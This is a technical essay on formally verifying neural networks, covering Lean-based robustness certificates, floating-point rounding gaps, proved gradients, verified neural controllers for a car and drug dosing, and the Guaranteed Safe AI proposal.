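The interval for s₀ is [0.1, 1.1] and the interval for s₁ is [0, 0.5]. These intervals allow the margin s₀ − s₁ to be as low as 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so they don't prove that it is positive. But the margin can't actually be that low, because s₀ is lowest at x = 0 and s₁ is highest at x = 1.

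CROWN, which Huan Zhang (also an author of the TorchLean paper) and others published in 2018, bounds the margin itself and keeps it as a formula in x. Since the margin subtracts the ReLU, a lower limit on the margin needs an upper limit on the ReLU. The input z = x − 0.5 runs from l = −0.5 to u = 0.5. The best straight line above ReLU on that range joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = 0.5(z + 0.5) = 0.5x.

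The margin is therefore at least x + 0.1 − 0.5x = 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. This proves the claim. The bound is exact in this case because the margin is 0.1 at x = 0.

In a larger network, CROWN works backwards through the layers from the margin. The sign of each neuron's coefficient in the margin determines whether CROWN uses the line above or the line below. Neurons that are always active or always inactive add no slack, since a straight line describes them exactly. Every other neuron adds some, and this can accumulate over many layers. Splitting the input region reduces the slack. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0.5, the ReLU is inactive on the left and active on the right, so the bounds on both halves are exact. But the number of pieces can double with each neuron that needs a split, so a lot of effort goes into choosing where to split.

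### Results on handwritten digits

The smaller experiment used a linear classifier for 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and 650 parameters. For each of 360 test images, the checker considered every input whose pixels all differ from the original by at most 0.02. The checker certifies an image when the correct digit's lowest possible score over these inputs is above the highest possible score of every other digit, as documented in TorchLean's *NN.Verification.Robustness.Digits*. The classifier was right on 349 images, and the checker certified 318 of them. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

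A linear classifier is simple enough to work out what this test misses. Let y be the correct digit, k another digit, and ε the largest allowed change to a pixel. Changing the pixels can lower the score of y by at most ε Σⱼ|Wyⱼ| and raise the score of k by at most ε Σⱼ|Wₖⱼ|. The checker therefore requires

margin > ε Σⱼ (|Wyⱼ| + |Wₖⱼ|).

But each pixel changes both scores at once, so the classifier is actually robust whenever

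margin > ε Σⱼ |Wyⱼ − Wₖⱼ|.

If a pixel has weight 3 for one digit and 2 for the other, it contributes 5 to the first sum and only 1 to the second. Some of the 31 images that the classifier got right but that received no certificate may therefore be robust. A few lines of Python could check all 31 exactly. George and colleagues use the experiment to show that the certificate refers to the same graph that Lean can run, and do not present it as a feat of verification.

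The harder experiment used MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel digits, and 30 queries from a benchmark in the 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. TorchLean's *NN.Examples.Verification.VNNComp.MnistFcVerify* describes a network with two hidden ReLU layers, which in the benchmark have 256 neurons each, giving the network about 270,000 weights. Each query describes a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, such as those where a wrong digit has the highest score. The verifier reports "safe" if it can rule out all the unsafe outputs.

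| Method | Where it ran | Proved safe, of 30 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, CPU | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, graphics card | 13 | 7.67 s |

The outside solver proved 13 queries, and the highest number reported as checked in Lean is six. No method settled the other 17. Importing the solver's optimized slopes made Lean faster but did not help it prove any additional queries. George and colleagues think that proving more would take better bounds on the hidden neurons, or splitting. In their design, a solver result counts as a TorchLean claim only after the Lean checker has replayed the exported bounds.

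### Which results are theorems

A compiled Lean program, running in ordinary 64-bit floating point, checked the six MNIST results that George and colleagues call "Lean-verified". Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the label could mislead readers into thinking that Lean's kernel has accepted six theorems about the network. The kernel can't reason about the program's arithmetic, because Lean's logic doesn't define the language's built-in floating-point operations.

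| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| True values lie within the intervals, for every supported graph | Kernel-checked theorem about real numbers |
| True values lie within the CROWN bounds | Kernel-checked theorem, given a sound rule for each operation |
| 318 digit images certified | Output of a checker program |
| 6 MNIST queries proved | Output of a checker program |
| 13 MNIST queries proved | Output of a solver outside Lean |

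According to TorchLean's main page, a guarantee about the network requires the checker's soundness theorem and its premises as well as the checker's acceptance, and a Lean proof also requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate. The theorems are about real numbers, while the program rounds. For imported certificates, the interval theorem requires each interval to equal the recomputed one, but the running checkers accept bounds that agree within a tolerance, to allow for numbers rounded when written to a file. TorchLean does not yet have a complete theorem for the CROWN checker as it runs in floating point, according to its documentation.

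LeanCert, another Lean library, avoids some of this by running its checks in exact arithmetic, for instance with fractions, and then applying a theorem that turns a successful check into a statement about real numbers. Lean can also accept the result of compiled code as a proof step. According to the Lean reference manual, the command that lists a theorem's axioms then reports `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a reader can see that the proof relies on more than the kernel.

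Rounding probably matters little for the digit classifier's results. Adding 65 numbers of moderate size in 64-bit arithmetic produces an error of around one part in 10¹⁴, so rounding could make a certificate false only if the margin were almost exactly zero. I would be surprised if even one of the 318 were wrong for this reason.

The shortfall is larger for deep networks, where errors pass through many layers, and it grows further if the deployed network uses lower precision than the checker did.

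### Earlier checkers and larger networks

In 2023 Achim Brucker and Amy Stell published a formal model of feedforward networks in the proof assistant Isabelle. George and colleagues cite this work as a predecessor of TorchLean. Brucker and Stell's prototype imported networks trained in TensorFlow, so that a user could state and prove properties of a particular network in Isabelle's logic. They demonstrated it on a network that recognizes digits on a dot-matrix display.

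Work on the solver Marabou instead started with a powerful verifier whose answers needed checking. To test a claim, Marabou looks for an input that violates it. It splits the search into cases according to whether each ReLU is active, and each case reduces to a set of linear inequalities. If no input satisfies them, the Farkas lemma guarantees a short proof that multiplies the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them to reach an obvious contradiction.

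Interval bounds could not prove that the output y of the four-node network above is always at least 0.15, but splitting on the second ReLU can. Let d = x₁ − x₂, which is positive throughout the input region, and suppose that y < 0.15. If the second ReLU is active, then y = d + (0.2 − d) = 0.2, contradicting y < 0.15. If it is inactive, then 0.2 − d ≤ 0 and y = d, so d − 0.15 < 0. Adding these two inequalities gives 0.05 < 0, which is also a contradiction. The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for the two inequalities (1 and 1). Checking it takes only addition and multiplication, however long the solver took to find it.

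Marabou's original proof checker was much simpler than the solver, but nobody had proved its code correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that can calculate with exact numbers. Exact arithmetic deals with the rounding problem inside the checker, and rounding is the weakest point of TorchLean's experiments. The export problem remains, because the proof starts from the network description that Marabou received.

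Solvers without machine-checked proofs handle much larger networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, to its benchmarks. That is roughly 500 times as many weights as the MNIST network has and 200,000 times as many as the digit classifier. Solvers have proved robustness claims about VGG-16, though some of those claims let only a few pixels change. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is another 50 times larger. It also uses softmax, which is an obstacle for TorchLean in addition to size.

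### What a small pixel change represents

Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give a different answer. An attacker who can edit an image file pixel by pixel could use this. A robustness certificate rules out every such attack within the stated limit.

The limit in the digit experiment, however, is very small: pixel values can change by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dataset stores each pixel as one of 17 levels of grey, spaced 0.0625 apart on that scale. Of the infinitely many inputs that each certificate covers, the original image is therefore the only one the dataset could contain.

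Ordinary variation is much larger than the certified change. If a stroke moves by one pixel, some pixels can go from white to black, which is 50 times that change. Different pens, lighting and camera angles also change many pixels at once in related ways. A box that allowed for all of this would also contain images of other digits, so no classifier could be robust on it.

Robustness does not mean that the answer is right. The experiment certifies only correctly classified images, which requires knowing the correct label. When the deployed network classifies a new image, the same calculation could show that all nearby inputs receive the same answer, but that answer could be wrong for all of them.

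Small perturbations make more sense when they correspond to a physical quantity. Le and colleagues could compare their certified bound with errors on real radio transmitters because such systems have to withstand signal noise. A perturbation of 0.02 has no comparable connection to how people write or scan digits.

The failures in use that George and colleagues point to are mostly software bugs. TorchLean can formally describe some of these without involving any perturbation. While a language model is trained to predict the next word, a mask is supposed to hide later words from it. If the mask is wrong, the model may still run and produce plausible text. TorchLean's guide expresses this bug as an exact claim about the attention weights that the mask should block. For a deployed model, somebody would still have to show that the GPU code computes the same thing as the Lean definition.

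Checking a model's outputs is another way to avoid choosing a perturbation, and it works for models too large to verify because Lean never has to represent the network. In one of TorchLean's examples, a 3D vision model called WildDet3D locates an object in a photograph and reports a 3D box around it. Lean recomputes where the box should appear in the picture and checks that it lies in front of the camera and within the image. A theorem guarantees that any result the checker accepts meets these conditions. Lean accepted one of the model's results, but the same result failed a stricter check against the 2D box that the model had reported. These checks cover only geometry, so a correctly projected box around an empty patch of floor would pass.

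## Proofs over real numbers and programs in floating point

TorchLean's soundness theorems are about real numbers, but networks run in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 back, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

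| Order of addition | Real numbers | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 1 | 0 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a classifier uses this sum to compute the winning class's lead over the runner-up. In real arithmetic, the lead is provably 1, but a program that adds in the first order computes a lead of 0.

Interval arithmetic that allows for rounding can still miss a result that the program might compute. A verifier that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up gets [0, 2] in the first order, which contains both answers. In the second order nothing needs rounding, so it gets [1, 1], which contains the real sum but not the 0 that floating point gives in the first order. Programs often do not fix the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and how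 many inputs the program handles at once.

### Refuting certified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's certificates false in practice. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The verifier they used, MIPVerify, is complete, meaning that in principle it either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. Its answers therefore leave no margin for rounding errors.

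For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify would only just certify it, then searched within the certified region for an image that the running network classified differently. They did this for five ways of computing a convolution (a layer that slides a small filter across the image) in PyTorch. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

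| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. With the same weights and certificates, changing the GPU method raised the number of refuted CIFAR-10 cases from 6 to 25.

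The dimmed images were at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary certificates fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations for unaltered test images. Slack in the bounds gives some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false certificates for the dimmed images. But by choosing the weights, Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified wrongly. They reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger perturbation than needed, because whoever controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger than any fixed allowance.

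### Unknown precision and order

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the program's own precision, rounding and order of addition. If the program may add in any order, there are always some inputs for which a verifier's interval misses a possible output, as [1, 1] did above. Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve this. The researchers suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, so a verifier probably can't search for it efficiently.

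They also built digit classifiers with hidden components that change the answers under a particular precision or order of addition. One classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic but on 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, scored 98.11% when it classified images in batches of ten but 0.11% when it classified them one at a time.

None of the eight verifiers the researchers tried caught the networks that depended on precision. All eight also missed one of the networks that depended on order, but that network behaved normally in every environment the researchers tested. Missing it counts as a failure only if a verifier must cover every conceivable order.

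The attacks require control over the weights and some knowledge of where the network will run. They matter most to someone who accepts a network from an outsider because it has a certificate. A company that trains its own networks has more reason to ask how much damage rounding errors do when no one is exploiting them.

### Adding rounding error to the certificate

Murray (2026) examined both situations in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He tested a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the winning class's lead by at most Lε. It certifies the input as robust if the lead is greater than Lε.

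For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples only at tiny perturbations, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard perturbations for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found no ordinary image that refuted a certificate. He then altered the networks so that very large values arose inside them and cancelled out before the output, which changes almost nothing in real arithmetic. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate (down from 98.40%), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of them. The certifier treats the ordinary and altered networks alike because its calculation leaves out the size of the rounding errors.

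A larger L would not fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead subtracts separate allowances for rounding and requires

m − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0,

where m is the lead that the program computes for the original input, E₀ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E₁ bounds the error for any input within distance ε. The argument starts with the program's output for a nearby input and moves to the real-number output, at a cost of E₁. It then uses L to reach the real-number output for the original input, and pays E₀ to get back to what the program computed there.

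These allowances come from a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum, roughly the number of terms times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the three-number sum above, the bound is 3 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 6. The actual error was at most 1, so the bound is loose, but it holds for every order of addition. The objection about order therefore does not apply to networks built from plain sums, provided the precision is known. Murray checked his theory in Rocq, but the Rocq version covers only sums computed one term after another.

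| Network | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with proved allowances | Certified, with measurements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit values. The 64-bit run has rounding errors too, but a proved bound shows that they are tiny. Adding this bound to the measured difference gives an upper limit on the 32-bit error for that image. The 64-bit run also shows how large the values inside the network are, which tightens the allowance for nearby inputs. The result is still a guarantee because the theorem accounts for the measurement's own error, whereas Zhu's estimates of λ₀ left a premise uncertified.

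The weakest part is the certifier behind these figures, a Python program of about 2,000 lines that follows the Rocq theory but has not itself been proved correct. Murray checked that its real-number part reproduces the verified certifier's outputs, and the program rejected every false certificate he had found.

### Gradients proved over the reals

Training programs have the same gap between real and floating-point arithmetic, and mistakes in them are harder to notice. A program that computes the wrong gradient may still lower the loss, but more slowly, and the developer may blame the data or the settings.

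Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used Lean to find such mistakes. In their introductory example, a programmer wants the slope of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean works out the true slope and is left with the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is false except at x = 0, and the right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have written.

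Their system, Certigrad, trains networks that make random choices as they run. The loss is then an average over those choices, and the program estimates its gradient from random samples. The main theorem states that the estimates are right on average:

E[computed gradient] = ∇ E[loss].

The theorem has several premises, for example that the relevant integrals exist. Selsam and colleagues wrote another program that proves these premises for particular models, and used it on the model they trained. They took basic facts, such as the gradient rules for exp and log, as axioms. Their first axioms left out some necessary conditions. Correcting the axioms added premises to the theorem but required no changes to the training code.

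When it runs, Certigrad uses floating-point numbers in place of real numbers and Eigen, a C++ library, for the matrix operations. The theorem doesn't cover either substitution. In a test on MNIST, Certigrad trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Each pass through the data took only 7% longer, so a proved training program need not be slow. The matching losses are weak evidence about the effects of rounding, because TensorFlow rounds too.

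TorchLean has a more general theorem about backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients. For a graph G, an input x and a seed s,

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s.

Here DG(x) is the table of slopes at x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The ᵀ swaps the rows and columns. The seed gives each output a weight. For a single loss, the seed is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

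For the four-node network from the section on TorchLean, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the linear layer outputs 0.3 and −0.1, so the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. Backpropagation starts with 1 at the output, and the final addition passes 1 back to each ReLU. The active ReLU passes back 1, and the inactive ReLU passes back 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by the first layer's transposed weights gives (1, −1), which is the correct gradient because y = x₁ − x₂ near this point.

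George and colleagues proved the gradient rule for each operation separately and then showed that correct rules combine correctly in any graph. The proof requires every operation to have a derivative. ReLU has none at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so for networks with ReLU the theorem applies only where no ReLU receives exactly 0. When one does, the program still returns a gradient by convention, and that gradient can be wrong. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but a program that sets ReLU's slope at 0 to 0 computes a gradient of 0 at x = 0. Exact zeros are not rare in practice, since a neuron with no bias receives one whenever its part of the image is completely black.

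By November 2026, TorchLean had proofs of this kind for all 166 numerical inputs of its operators that take a fixed number of inputs. Its separate theorems for kinks state what the program returns there, but not that the returned value is a derivative.

### Training proved gradients on GPUs

In *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, Koonce (2026) proved gradients correct for whole image classifiers, including ResNet-34, which has about 22 million weights, and ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. Both are far larger than the networks with Lean-checked robustness certificates. A gradient theorem holds for all values of the weights, so proving it doesn't require computing bounds that get looser with every layer.

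Lean takes a description of the network and generates a single graph of a complete training step, including the loss, the gradients and the weight update. Koonce proved that each weight update in the graph represents the correct step over the real numbers. A compiler then turns the graph into GPU code.

The project compiles its main training runs with XLA. For tests, Koonce compiles the Lean version with IREE, an independent compiler, and compares it with a reference version written in Google's JAX library. A compiler bug would probably make the two versions disagree, unless both compilers had it.

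He also compared full training runs on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs. ResNet-34 reached 74.14% accuracy and ViT-Tiny 71.61%. All seven main runs came within 0.2 percentage points of their JAX references. This test can miss small errors in the gradients, because a network can often learn well despite them. Comparing the gradients directly is stricter, but it covers only the inputs tested.

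Koonce lists what users still have to trust: the conversion from real numbers to 32-bit floating-point numbers, the code that prints each operation as text for the compiler, and the compilers with their supporting software.

### Machine arithmetic defined in Lean

George and colleagues dealt with the first of these by defining 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean. Their model, IEEE32Exec, follows the IEEE 754 standard bit by bit, including infinities and the special value NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0. Unlike Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, this model is part of Lean's logic.

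Bit patterns are awkward in proofs, so TorchLean has a second model in which each operation computes the exact real result and then rounds it. George and colleagues proved that the two models agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or becomes NaN. They can therefore prove a rounding bound in the second model and apply it to a program that runs in the bit-level one.

TorchLean now uses the FloatLib library for its configurable arithmetic. FloatLib can read the Lean code of an operator and prove a bound on its rounding error. TorchLean also has a bound for a whole transformer block. Its premises include limits on the weights and on the exact values inside the block, and anyone applying the bound to a particular model would have to establish those limits.

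Running a program in the bit-level model is extremely slow. George and colleagues timed one step in training a neural controller, the search for states in which the controller violates its stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, about 80,000 times as long. The results also differed, with 9 of 10 candidate states violating the condition in PyTorch and 7 of 10 in TorchLean.

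### Testing GPU code against its specification

TorchLean's proofs do not cover GPU code, but each GPU routine has a specification in Lean. The routine's output is meant to be close to the specified output under stated conditions, such as the number format and the order of additions. The developers test this against PyTorch and other software but have not proved it.

George and colleagues proved in Lean that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention in blocks, equals ordinary attention, but it is easy to read too much into this theorem. In the simplified code in their paper, the definition of FlashAttention ignores the block sizes and calls ordinary attention, so the two are equal by definition. The theorem allows one operation to replace the other in a graph but, as the paper makes clear, does not show that any GPU routine computes either of them. TorchLean's newer bound on the rounding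 error of FlashAttention's block-by-block calculation is more informative, though it is also about a definition in Lean.

Tests of GPU code need a tolerance, because two correct runs can add numbers in different orders and get different results. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking computations that somebody else ran, sets tolerances for each operator from both proved rounding bounds and percentiles of measured errors. Proved bounds never reject a correct run but can be wide enough to accept an incorrect one. Measured thresholds are tighter, but a correct run on unusual inputs could exceed them.

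Lower precision makes the proved bounds much worse, and developers commonly run large language models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Murray's bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is far below 1. For the first layer of his CIFAR-10 network in 16-bit arithmetic, this product is 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5, and his certifier does not run. It runs on the other networks in 16-bit arithmetic but certifies nothing. Many layers in language models have even more inputs. GPUs often add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which would allow much better bounds, but Murray's theory assumes one number format throughout the network.

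## Neural controllers and the dispute over models of the world

The certificates in the last two sections describe a network on its own. A controller is part of a loop, in which it reads a sensor and gives a command that changes what the sensor reads next. To prove such a loop safe, researchers also need a mathematical model of whatever the network controls, and no proof can show that this model is accurate. In a small enough system, the whole argument fits on a page, so readers can easily see which parts are proved and which depend on measurement.

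### A car in a crosswind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) works through an example that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990 with a hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. A neural network reads a position sensor and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

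Let p be the car's position relative to the centre line, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the sensor reading. A prime marks the value one time step later:

- w′ = w + a, where the wind shift a is between −1 and 1;
- p′ = p + v + w′;
- s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is between −0.25 and 0.25;
- v′ = v + N(s′, s), where N is the network.

The network's inputs are the two latest readings. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, gave it three fully connected layers and a single output. Vehicle is the tool that both papers describe, and it has its own small language for properties of networks. With shortened names, the property that the car's controller must have reads:

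```
@network
steer : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
safe = forall x .
  -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25 =>
  -1.25 < steer x ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25
```

Here `x ! 0` is the latest reading and `x ! 1` is the one before it. If both are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output, plus twice the latest reading, minus the earlier one, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres, so the property covers every reading that can occur while the car is on the road.

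Vehicle passes this property to Marabou, the solver that splits on whether each ReLU is active. The network expects inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, with a reading of x metres entering as (x + 4)/8, so Vehicle first rewrites the property in those units. Marabou then looks for scaled inputs x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 whose output y satisfies either

y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 or y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75.

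If neither search finds anything, the network has the property. The automatic rewriting is useful because nobody would recognize these two inequalities as a statement about a car, and a mistake in writing them by hand would be hard to spot.

The proof assistant then accepts the result without proving it. In Rocq, Vehicle represents the network as an unknown function, without its weights, and states the property as an axiom about that function. In Isabelle, Vehicle instead makes the property a premise of every theorem that uses it. The Agda and Rocq versions can also look up Marabou's stored answer together with a fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof fails until Marabou has run again. Users still have to trust both Marabou and Vehicle, because a stored answer is not a certificate. Vehicle's training and solver interfaces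 come to about 60,000 lines of Haskell. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import the kind of certificate that Desmartin and colleagues' checker accepts.

The proof about the car uses nothing about N except this one property. Let r stand for N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s, which the property keeps between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting the equations into each other gives the car's next position:

p″ = r + a′ − 2e′ + e,

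where a′ is the next wind shift and e the error in the earlier reading. The old positions, the velocity and the wind speed have all cancelled. The remaining terms add up to less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, which is half the width of the road. So if the car was on the road at the last two steps, it is still there at the next one, and by induction it stays there forever. (A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air moves at most 1 metre in its first step.)

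Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra. Induction is its main advantage over automatic tools that compute every state a system could reach, step by step, because those tools rarely get past a few hundred steps.

| Quantity | Value | How to establish it for a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Half the road's width | 3 | Measure the road |
| Largest wind shift per step | 1 | Wind records |
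| Largest sensor error | 0.25 | Sensor tests |
| Change in velocity after a command | Exactly as commanded | Driving tests |
| Limit on r | 1.25 | Solver's proof about the network |
| Limit on the car's position | 3 | Proof assistant, from all of the above |

Nobody measured the first four numbers for this example. Daggitt and colleagues call it a toy scenario, chosen because it fits in a paper. The guarantee depends on those numbers being accurate, and they leave no margin for error. If the sensor could be off by 0.3 metres instead of 0.25, the sum would be 3.15 and the proof would fail.

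The theorem also takes the equations as a premise. They limit how fast the wind can change but not how strong it can get. If the wind shifts by 1 in the same direction a hundred times in a row, its speed reaches 100, and the car stays on the road only because its own sideways velocity has reached about 100 in the other direction. The theorem covers this case correctly, but no real car could move that way. The same equations show that the example does not need a neural network, because a controller that returned s − 2s′ would make r zero and keep the car within 1.75 metres of the centre.

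### Dosing an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues also apply the method to a device that gives a patient repeated doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Here the network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, the next dose. The model of the patient is a standard formula for the concentration at time t after a dose D:

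C(D, t) = D kₐ (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)) / (V(kₐ − kₑ)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and V is the volume of blood. In the example, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5 and V is 10. A dose then has its greatest effect after about 0.25 units of time, when it adds about 0.0415D to the concentration.

The device gives a dose every 2 units of time, so the effect of every earlier dose is already falling when the next one arrives. The total concentration afterwards can therefore never exceed the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose. If the network keeps that sum at or below the safe limit of 30, the patient is safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies. At a concentration of 20, for instance, the network may give a dose of at most about 241. The Rocq proof of this argument takes about 1,200 lines because it needs derivatives, exponentials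 and logarithms.

Marabou cannot handle the property in exactly this form. The version exported to Rocq requires every dose to be greater than zero and, for concentrations within 1% of the limit, only requires the dose to be below 0.001. This lets a patient at exactly 30 exceed the limit by up to 0.00004. The difference has no medical importance, but the theorem assumes that the sum never exceeds 30, which the exported property does not quite guarantee.

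The measurements matter much more. Absorption and elimination rates differ between patients. The Rocq proof holds for any two different positive rates, but Marabou checked the network for one particular pair, so a new patient would require another run. Unlike the car's controller, this network receives the exact concentration that the formula predicts, with no allowance for error in a blood test. Satisfying the safety property also doesn't show that the treatment works, since a network that always gave a tiny dose would satisfy it.

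### Lyapunov functions

A controller must often return a system to a target state as well as keep it within limits. A drone, for example, should return to level flight after a gust. Engineers prove this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x of the system. The number is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must keep falling as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For systems that move in steps, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses a theorem under which these conditions guarantee that the system approaches its target from every state in a set, provided that it never leaves the set.

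A system can leave the checked range even while V falls. Suppose that a system moves from x to −x/2 at each step, that V(x) = x², and that a verifier has checked that V falls for every x from −1 to 3. Starting from 3, the system moves to −1.5. V falls from 9 to 2.25, but −1.5 is outside the checked range. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a general remedy, which is to find the smallest value of V among the states just outside the checked range that the system could reach in one step. In the example, that value is 1. The guarantee then covers only starting states where V is below that value, so x must be between −1 and 1.

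TorchLean includes an example of this kind, in which the controller and V are both neural networks. As with robustness certificates, search and checking are separate. An outside program proposes the two networks, and Lean computes bounds on V and its rate of change over a region of states. The results are more modest than the car proof. Besides the slow search described in the previous section, George and colleagues report an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box of states. A state with positive loss violates the stability condition, so certifying the box would require a bound of zero or lower.

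Solvers outside proof assistants already verify drone controllers in this way, but the model of the drone may itself be a trained network. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) concerns a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so that solvers don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof for this benchmark shows that the controller stabilizes the approximation. Extending the result to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation error, and even those equations only approximate a real quadrotor.

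### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. For the car, the world model is the four equations, the specification is that the car stays within 3 metres of the centre, and the verifier is Marabou together with the proof assistant. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, under Dalrymple's direction.

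Published proofs are still far from this goal. Daggitt and colleagues believe their dosing proof is the first in a general-purpose proof assistant to cover a neural controller in a continuously changing system for unlimited time. The proof's world model is a single formula for one drug.

Large language models are too big for any solver to handle as Marabou handled the car's controller. Supporters of the proposal therefore often suggest leaving the AI system unverified. It would design a program, a device or a plan and supply a proof that the design is safe, and a small trusted checker would have to accept the proof before anyone could use the design. In 2024 this seemed to require a large improvement in automated theorem proving. That improvement has happened, so the main obstacles are now the world model and the specification.

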